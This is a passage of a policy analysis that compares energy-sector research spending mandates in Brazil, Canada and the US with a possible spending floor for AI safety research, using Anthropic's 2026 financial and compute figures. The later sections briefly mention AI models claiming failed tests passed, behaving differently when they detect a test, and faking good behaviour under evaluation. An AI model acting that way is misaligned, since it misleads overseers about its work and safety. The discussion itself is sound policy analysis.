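*Informativo Tarifário do Setor Elétrico* (Ministério de Minas e Energia, 2026) explains that ANEEL sets a distributor's tariff to bring in a required revenue, which has two parts. The first covers electricity purchases, transmission and sector charges, including the research charge. The second covers the cost of running the network. ANEEL allows a standard amount for the second part, so a well-run company can keep some of what it saves. Under Britain's early price caps, research was among the costs a company could cut to increase its profit.

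Suppose a distributor would have net operating revenue of R$9.9 billion without the research and efficiency obligation. ANEEL raises the tariff to bring in R$10 billion, and the company owes 1% of that, or R$100 million:

| R$ million a year | No obligation | Cost in the tariff | Cost left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net operating revenue | 9,900 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Other costs | 9,200 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
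| Research and efficiency | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Profit | 700 | 700 | 601 |

If a company can pass the cost of the obligation on to its customers, they pay about 1% more and its profit doesn't change. If it can't, its profit falls by 14%, because profit is only a small part of revenue.

The ministry's figures show how small the real charge is. Distributors' required revenue for the first half of 2026 was R$155.9 billion. Sector charges, not counting the much larger CDE charge for subsidies, made up 5.39% of it, and research made up about 15% of those charges:

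0.0539 × 0.1529 × R$155.9 billion ≈ R$1.3 billion

That is 0.8% of required revenue. It probably includes the efficiency money, since research alone would come to about half as much.

American utilities once had even better terms. State regulators let them earn a fixed return on approved research projects, according to *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. Utilities could therefore profit from research as well as recover its cost.

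### How an oil company bids less

An oil company cannot raise the world price to pay for research, but it can lower its bid. Take a field whose lifetime revenue is worth R$100 billion today. After all other costs, taxes and a normal return for investors, R$5 billion is left, so that is the most a company would pay for the field. A research obligation of 1% of revenue costs R$1 billion:

| R$ billion, present value | No obligation | Known before the bid | Added after the bid |
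|---|---|---|---|
| Left before research and the bid | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research obligation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paid to the state | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain or loss beyond a normal return | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If bidders know about the obligation when they bid, the state receives R$1 billion less and in effect pays for the research. If the state adds the obligation later, the company pays, which helps explain why Newfoundland's operators fought their spending rule in court and in arbitration.

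Bids won't always fall by the full cost. A company that expects to gain R$400 million from the research would lower its offer by only R$600 million. If competition is weak and the winner would have paid well under R$5 billion anyway, the obligation may come out of its profit instead. The obligation may also leave a marginal field with no bidders.

There is little direct evidence that bids were lower. Jannuzzi reported that São Paulo was worried about the sale price of its electricity companies, but this was the seller's expectation and not a measured discount. The worry also suggests that buyers could not yet count on passing the cost on to customers. Until Congress created ANEEL, a privatised utility was regulated only by the terms of its sale contract.

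The government confirmed Petrobras's rights to its oldest fields without an auction, so the company could not offset the cost of the research obligation by lowering its bid. Petrobras's shareholders, including the federal government, bore that cost.

### Conditions that made the rules enforceable

Five other conditions helped governments impose these obligations, though each helped less than it might seem. Regulators already audited the companies' revenue, there were few companies, the companies could not move their assets, the state could withhold a licence, and the companies had little reason to keep research results from one another.

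ANEEL prescribes the accounts that electricity companies keep and can inspect the finances of distributors and transmission companies, according to the OECD's *Governance of ANEEL*. To avoid part of a 1% charge, a distributor would have to falsify figures that ANEEL already uses for other purposes. But audited revenue helps enforce the charge only if someone compares it with the payments, and the TCU found that nobody was making that comparison.

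A missed payment is easy to spot when few companies have to pay. The energy ministry lists 51 distributors, and the science fund's payment system can list every registered company that should have declared a payment in a given month but did not. Judging how the companies spend the money is much harder, and ANEEL's project reviews fell years behind despite the small number of companies.

Companies can't move oil fields or power lines to escape a research obligation. Newfoundland's operators kept producing while they fought the research spending rule, because leaving would have meant giving up fields worth billions. This constraint applies only to investments that companies have already made. They can still explore elsewhere, and a field eventually runs out, as Nova Scotia's gas fields did.

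Newfoundland's regulator could also refuse to renew an operator's authorisation to produce. ANEEL has a similar power to revoke authorisations and end concessions, but over a third of Brazil's electricity companies were still in default on their research obligations in 2019. The threat was probably less credible in Brazil, because a city needs its distributor every day and ANEEL would have to find a replacement, so a fine is more realistic for most defaults.

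Distributors in different states do not compete for the same customers, so one loses nothing when another copies its method for finding faulty transformers. Oil companies compete for new fields, but a rival's lower costs barely affect the world price at which they sell. Where companies compete directly for customers, shared research can help one take customers from another. American utilities became less willing to pay for shared research once they expected such competition.

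### Brazil's generators

Brazil's generators owe 1% of revenue for research although many sell in competitive markets, so companies can carry the obligation without a monopoly. According to the OECD, ANEEL does not set the price of electricity sold to free-market customers, who choose their supplier. The TCU's statement that research money comes from customers' tariffs is therefore too simple for these sales.

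Suppose a hydroelectric company sells power at R$200 per megawatt-hour and owes R$2 of that for research. If all its competitors owe the same, the market price can rise by about R$2, and customers pay for the research. But if an exempt solar company can still supply the customer at R$200, the hydroelectric company has to match that price and absorb the R$2.

Other generators have more protection. A company bidding for a long-term contract in a regulated auction can include the research cost in its price, much as an oil company subtracts it from its bid. ANEEL sets the tariffs of some older hydroelectric plants directly, so it can allow for the cost.

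The obligation on generators has survived since 2000. A dam's owner cannot move it and would rather give up 1% of revenue than stop selling electricity. Now that new wind and solar projects are no longer exempt, older generators are at less of a disadvantage. Monopolies can recover the cost more easily, but a small charge can last in a competitive market if most competitors pay it.

ANEEL supervises generators less closely, however. It inspects their technical performance but not their finances, so nobody routinely audits the revenue on which they owe the 1%. The TCU's totals for required and actual spending combine generators with network companies, so they cannot show whether generators complied less well.

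### The Gas Research Institute

The American gas industry set up the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, during a gas shortage, to pay laboratories and universities for research that would benefit the whole industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, approved GRI's programmes in advance. From 1978 to 1992, member pipelines added the same surcharge to each unit of gas they carried and passed the money to GRI. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) describes the pipelines in this period as conduits for their customers' money.

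From the late 1980s, more customers could choose between pipelines or switch to another fuel, and they began to demand discounts. Each pipeline owed GRI a fixed sum every year, whether or not it had collected the money from customers. If a pipeline's full price was 50 cents, including 1 cent for GRI, and a customer would pay only 45, the pipeline still owed GRI the cent. Two members, ANR Pipeline and United Gas Pipe Line, resigned because their shareholders were paying for the research.

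In 1993 FERC approved a compromise that let pipelines take discounts out of the surcharge first and pay GRI only what they collected. This protected the pipelines, but customers who could not negotiate a discount paid a larger share of the cost, and GRI's income became less stable.

In April 1997 FERC proposed a surcharge for GRI's core research that no pipeline could discount and no customer could avoid. William Hogan, a member of GRI's board, had told FERC that voluntary funding would fail because companies would benefit from the research whether or not they paid. But opposition to a permanent charge was strong enough to force a settlement, which FERC approved in April 1998. It reduced GRI's funding from the industry in steps until 2002, then kept it level through 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998):

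| Year | $ million |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 164 |
| 1999 | 132 |
| 2000 | 98 |
| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002–2004 | 60 a year |

These sums add up to $644 million. The Fertilizer Institute, a trade group opposed to the surcharge, later said that GRI had recovered $688 million.

GRI combined with another research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. In July 2004 the institute asked FERC to approve another surcharge, worth $48 million a year for five years. *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reports that the gas utilities' association put the cost at 67 cents a year per household. Gas producers and industrial customers opposed the charge. At the proposed 0.56 cents per dekatherm (about a thousand cubic feet), a factory using 20 million dekatherms a year would have paid up to $112,000. The few large users therefore had much more reason to oppose the charge than millions of households had to support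 it.

FERC refused the application on 18 November 2004, and the old surcharge ended that December. *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) held that the new institute was GRI's successor and was bound by the promise to stop collecting. FERC was enforcing that settlement, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether the research was worth its cost.

### The Electric Power Research Institute

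Electric utilities had a similar institute, but membership was voluntary. They set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972–73 as an alternative to a proposal in Congress for a federal agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. Members paid dues set by a fixed formula, passed the cost on to customers and shared all the results. At its peak, EPRI's members owned about 90% of American generating capacity, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*.

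GAO told Congress that contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, in 1995 dollars. Of the 80 companies it contacted, 12 had left EPRI and most of the others paid less. Utilities' total research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996. Research managers said their companies were cutting costs to prepare for competition and moving money to private projects with quick returns. Customers in the first states to open their markets were only beginning to choose suppliers in 1998, so the expectation of competition was enough to cause the cuts.

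EPRI declined when its member utilities expected to lose both guaranteed cost recovery and protection from rivals. Because members were free to leave, the decline is not evidence that a compulsory percentage would have failed. Some research managers suggested replacing the dues with a charge on all electricity entering the grid, so that companies that did not pay for research could not undercut those that did.

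### The cost of guaranteed recovery

Pass-through also weakens a company's reason to spend carefully. Suppose a distributor must spend R$20 million on its own projects and gets the same results for R$15 million. The other R$5 million stays in its research account for another project, so shareholders gain nothing from the saving. They also lose nothing if a project proves useless, unless ANEEL disallows the cost.

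Someone else therefore has to protect the customers who pay. In 1989, a US federal appeals court found that FERC had not properly examined whether GRI's research on gas appliances was likely to benefit those customers within a reasonable time. The court told FERC to weigh those benefits before approving such work.

Guaranteed funding can support research that no single company would choose, but some of the research it supports may go unused. EPRI did more to ensure that its research was used after it lost its guaranteed income. In the 1980s, only about 10% of its results in some areas came into wide use within three to five years. In the 1990s, it let members choose which projects to fund and withheld the results from members that had not paid for them. According to the National Academies, whose account relies on interviews with EPRI's own managers, this largely solved the problem of unused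 research. The managers recognised that members would neglect long-term and risky work, so EPRI reserved about 12% of its budget for it.

Charging customers also makes the research money a target when prices rise. Brazil's average household tariff more than doubled in the ten years after 2013, before adjusting for inflation. In June 2026 the household tariff of Copel, the distributor in Paraná, rose by 19.55%, even after ANEEL postponed part of the increase. Redirecting a 0.8% charge could offset only a small part of such a rise, but it is easier for a government than cutting payments for electricity under contract. Brazil used research money for tariff relief during the pandemic.

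The oil clause avoids this pressure because its cost does not appear on anyone's electricity bill. But if the clause lowers bids, a government that wants more money from its next auction has a reason to leave it out.

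## What a spending floor for AI safety research could take from these cases

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (October 2023; revised in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. A law imposing such a spending floor would have to define a research budget and specify who checks the spending, neither of which the paper did.

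### What companies and campaigners have proposed

The 2026 proposals for American legislation mostly concern what AI developers must do and prove, rather than what they must spend. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a federal regulator set minimum safety standards, examine each large developer and collect quarterly reports on the automation of its research. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's requests to Congress, which include common testing, independent assessments and incident reporting. Neither proposal includes a spending minimum. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing companies' safety practices is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part.

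No law in force appears to set a minimum either. According to ARI, three American states require developers to publish safety frameworks, but these laws do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House on monitoring their models. The accord reserves no computing power for safety research (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

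The closest thing to a spending floor is one option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It would have developers use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that outsiders can see. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable, so the proposal is mainly a way to slow AI development.

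### What one developer would owe

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied for a stock market listing in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. A spending floor of 1% of revenue would require the company to spend $170 million on safety research for those three months.

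Research spending is harder to establish, but computing costs give a rough idea. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year. The other 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users:

0.73 × $5.56 billion ≈ $4.06 billion

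This overstates research computing because it includes free users, but it leaves out researchers' salaries.

| Rule | Base | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | 11,600 | 116 |
| 1% of research computing | 4,060 | 41 |
| One third of research computing | 4,060 | 1,353 |
| 25% of all computing | 5,560 | 1,390 |

*$ million, second quarter of 2026. Calculated from figures in Nolan and Gan.*

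Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan cautions that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Six percent of the $4.06 billion is about $240 million a quarter, twice what a 1% revenue rule would have required, so Anthropic could have complied without doing any more research. Even if the true share were half the estimate, the rule would have required almost no additional spending.

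A floor of one third would change much more. If Anthropic kept its total research computing constant and raised the safety share from 6% to 33%, the computing left for other research would fall by 29%. To avoid that cut, it would have to increase its total research computing by 41%. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these estimates do not separate safety from other research and development.

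### Which enabling conditions AI developers lack

Brazil's electricity distributors recover their research costs through a regulated tariff, but AI developers set their own prices, and competition limits what they can charge. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If every seller owed the same 1%, prices could rise by about that much, as they can among Brazil's electricity generators. But a developer outside the law's reach could undercut the sellers that owed it, and some developers release models that anyone can run without paying the developer.

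AI developers also don't bid for a concession, so they can't deduct the cost of a floor from what they pay the state. A floor imposed now would resemble Newfoundland's rule, which came after the oil companies had invested. Governments do have some power over releases. ARI states that the Trump administration regularly blocks new models from being released, on criteria it has not specified. A threat to withhold approval is most believable for a new model, because nobody depends on it yet. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks already use, just as a regulator hesitates to shut down a city's electricity distributor.

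A company can make heavy losses and still have the money to meet a spending floor. A floor of 1% of revenue would have added $170 million to Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, an increase of 30%, but the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge. Fast growth is a more practical problem, because 1% of Anthropic's revenue rose from $14 million to $170 million a quarter in a year, and few universities or research groups could expand at that rate. Colombia's royalties for science also arrived faster than its departments could spend them.

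A spending floor would work better as a condition of selling in a market than as a rule about where the computers are. Data centres are about as hard to move as power stations, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, but a company can run its research in a data centre in another country and copy the resulting model back. Requiring companies to do the research locally would add little to safety and could invite treaty claims like Mobil's against Canada.

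Foreign rivals matter more as the floor rises, because a large one takes computing power away from the race to build better models. Gan's model gives an idea of the delay. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used. At full speed, the period of rapid progress it describes lasts 18 months. If a developer cut its capability research by 29% throughout, the period would last:

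12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √0.71) ≈ 20 months

A two-month delay is well short of the year that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. The result depends on the assumed square root, and no one has measured this delay at a real company. Developers still worry about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying restraint, which a large spending floor would also need.

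AI developers differ most from energy companies in that they compete through research. Electricity distributors serve separate areas, so they lose little by sharing a discovery. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. American utilities cut their shared research as soon as they expected competition, which AI developers already face. Developers may still share safety results that give nobody a commercial advantage. A spending floor could add most to this kind of research, because developers have the least reason to pay for it.

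Some of the conditions do carry over. There are few large developers, and those that list their shares must publish audited revenue.

### The base

Revenue is easy to audit and hard to shrink, which is why Brazil's electricity law could rely on figures that ANEEL already collected. But if the floor were a share of revenue, a developer that spends billions before selling anything would owe nothing, and a company such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. A floor set as a share of research spending would apply directly to how a company divides its research between safety and capability, but it would also give the company a reason to reclassify research as product engineering to lower the sum it owes.

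A spending floor could be based on computing power, which is physical and measurable, but this would leave out salaries and require someone to separate safety research from other work. Gan notes that Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's costs while allowing reasonable approximations. The only earlier public guidelines it identifies came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

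A spending floor could use two bases, since no single one serves every purpose. Developers would put a small percentage of AI revenue toward research outside their companies and a share of their research computing toward safety work inside them. Brazil's electricity law similarly divides its money between public bodies and the companies' own projects. The outside part would be more likely to add research, because a developer could not meet it with work its staff already do.

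The law must also define which companies it covers, whatever the base. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that company-wide rules could apply above a certain level of annual spending on AI research or computing. ARI's test covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds exclude small companies, much as Brazil exempts small electricity cooperatives, but would include a large developer with no sales. That developer would owe the computing share but no cash.

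### Eligible research and who carries it out

The definitions in the *Frascati Manual* can separate research from routine work, but not safety research from other AI research. Bengio and colleagues offer a starting list that includes overseeing models more capable than their testers, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and testing them for dangerous abilities and undesirable goals. A narrower list would be easier to enforce, since "ethical use" could cover much ordinary product work.

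Tests that a developer must run before releasing a model should not count toward the spending floor. ANEEL excludes work that a network company's concession already requires, unless that work includes real research. By the same reasoning, inventing a better test for deception would qualify, but running an existing test on each new model would not.

Developers need to do some of the work themselves because only they have full access to their unreleased models, but outsiders are freer to study problems that embarrass a developer. Brazil's older oil contracts reserve half of the research money for universities and research institutes, and a floor could reserve all of the cash part for them. Outside researchers would also need access to models and computing power. If a developer supplied these in place of cash, the regulator should value them at cost, because valuing them at list price would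 let the developer meet much of its obligation with its own profit margin.

Independent reviewers should choose the outside projects, as the California Energy Commission does with most of the money from electricity customers. The fund could also borrow two features that ARI's blueprint proposes for safety inspections: developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no inspector could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A similar limit for research groups would guard against the kind of dependence that some Brazilian groups had on Petrobras.

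For research inside the companies, reviewers could approve the main subjects in advance and leave the methods to the researchers. Newfoundland's oil regulator shows that an agency can rule on eligibility before a company spends the money, but AI projects change too quickly for a separate ruling on every experiment.

### Unspent money, publication and diversion

Brazil let electricity companies hold up to two years of unspent research obligations while interest accumulated. Two years is far too long for AI. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because it reduces danger at every later stage. For the same loss of service to customers, a constant safety share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, while concentrating effort early lowers it to 51%. Those probabilities come from one scenario that Gan built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the ranking of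 the two approaches is more useful than the numbers.

A six-month limit on unspent cash would fit this better, with any remainder going to the independent fund. The fund should be able to keep the money longer if it is short of good proposals, to avoid the hasty spending that California's five-year deadline may encourage. Unused computing power can't be saved, since a chip that sits idle today can't do two days' work tomorrow, so developers would have to meet that part of the floor every quarter.

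Publication should be the default. ANEEL kept most final reports to itself, so other companies could not use research that electricity customers had paid for. AI safety researchers could share dangerous findings, such as a reliable way to get a model's help in making a pathogen, with the regulator and other developers in confidence. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a result, and a developer that wants it could fund the project without counting it toward the floor.

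The money also needs protection from the kind of diversion seen in Brazil. An AI safety spending law could follow California, where the utilities hold the money until the state agency has approved a grant, and could bar spending it on anything but research. A future legislature could still change the law, so these measures would delay diversion more than prevent it.

### When to impose the floor

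A government could try to avoid a long fight like Newfoundland's by announcing a spending floor well in advance and attaching it to new contracts or licences. Developers could include the cost in the price of a government contract, so taxpayers would bear part of it. A floor attached only to government contracts would also miss developers that do not sell to the government. Attaching it to a licence to release new models would reach more of them, but most governments would first have to create such a licence.

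The rate should start low because revenue is growing quickly. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a levy of 0.25% would raise about $170 million a year from that company alone. Raising the rate on a published timetable would give universities and independent groups time to hire. It would also let the government stop the increases if reviewers were running out of good proposals.

### Safety work that improves products

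An AI developer could often truthfully describe product research as safety research, because much work on honesty, reliability and following instructions is both. For example, a method that stops a programming assistant from claiming that failed tests have passed reduces deception, but it also makes the assistant more useful to paying customers, so the developer would probably have funded it without a spending floor. An electricity company, by contrast, has to misdescribe maintenance to count it as research.

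The incentive would grow with the floor. A developer at 6% could reach 15% by reclassifying a tenth of its other research computing:

6% + 0.1 × 94% ≈ 15%

To reach a third, it would have to reclassify 29%. In the Chinese tax programme described earlier, large companies relabelled about 24% of the research they reported, so relabelling on this scale is possible.

Gan's analysis also suggests that sorting safety work by whether it also advances capability is worth some effort. Gan compares a regulator that must set a rule before knowing how safety research behaves with one that is fully informed. In the main case with a small budget, the lack of information raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that increase, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. However,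 real projects do not fall neatly into these categories, and the analysis leaves out the cost of classifying them.

A practical rule would count dual-purpose work only up to a limit, such as a quarter of the computing obligation. The rest would have to be research with no clear product use, such as studying whether a model behaves differently when it can detect a test. Reviewers should also check whether a rise in reported safety computing coincides with an equal fall in computing used to refine products.

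### Automated researchers

Spending was already an imperfect measure of research when people did all of it, but a utility that paid for ten engineers for a year got roughly ten years of work. AI systems weaken this link between spending and work because the cost of an experiment can fall very quickly. Anthropic estimated that AI-led research used about 12% of its research computing in the same July week.

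Lehane writes that AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane also writes that OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, partly on making models safer. If OpenAI succeeds, a given sum could buy far more safety research than it does now, and a spending floor could become too easy to meet or needlessly expensive.

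A developer could also comply by having thousands of agents run experiments that nobody needs, with real computing and accurate invoices. Since the agents would usually be the developer's own models, it could charge itself any price unless the rules required it to bill at cost.

Researchers can measure some faults in a model, such as how often it gives false answers. The required spending could fund prizes for any method that reduces one of these faults in an independent test. But if most of the money depended on such tests, companies would neglect dangers that nobody can yet measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced models might fake good behaviour under evaluation, in which case the test results could be misleading.

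When work is harder to measure, someone has to judge which proposals are worth funding, and AI systems could write proposals much faster than experts can assess them. ANEEL took almost two and a half years on average to review human-written projects, and a reviewer facing ten times as many would fall further behind. It would help to limit how many proposals each group can submit, and to judge a company's whole programme while checking a random sample of projects in depth. Some of the money should pay for reviewers and for repeating important experiments.

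ARI proposes that developers report the share of computing they devote to autonomous research and how much of its output a human examines. It also asks whether supervisors face more output than they can properly assess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar figures, which outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor. A regulator with such data could reject research that no person had looked at, but it would still need experts to judge the quality of the rest.

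### A spending floor or a required outcome

Governments compelled energy research because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, and the case for a floor on AI safety spending starts from the same reason. A developer that spends heavily on safety may also fall behind one that does not, unless all are required to spend. A floor can support work years before any rule about a finished model would require it. Bengio and colleagues call for research into new methods partly because today's tests can find dangerous abilities but can't reliably rule them out.

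The argument against a spending floor is that spending is a poor measure of safety. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still release a dangerous model, while another with a small budget and a good method could release a safe one. Brazil's regulators spent two decades checking accounts without learning what the research had achieved. A floor might also become a target, and a developer now spending 6% could feel justified in cutting to a legal minimum of 3%.

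Required outcomes address the danger more directly. Bengio and colleagues propose safety cases, in which the developer must show, with evidence others can challenge, that its system will stay within acceptable limits. ARI's minimum standards and the tests OpenAI supports follow similar reasoning. These rules let developers find the cheapest way to be safe, and they can become stricter as models become more capable. But they are only as good as their tests, and a developer has little reason to pay for a test that might stop its own product.

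That gap is the best argument for a small, independently run levy alongside required outcomes. The levy could pay for better tests, research on dangers that current tests miss, and people able to challenge a developer's safety case. The argument for a large floor on companies' own spending is weaker. Only a high percentage would change what Anthropic already does, but relabelling and losing ground to rivals would also matter most at that level. A government that still wanted such a floor could first require developers to report their safety computing under common definitions for a year or two. This would give it a baseline for judging how much research the floor added, which Brazil's regulators lacked for their own rules.
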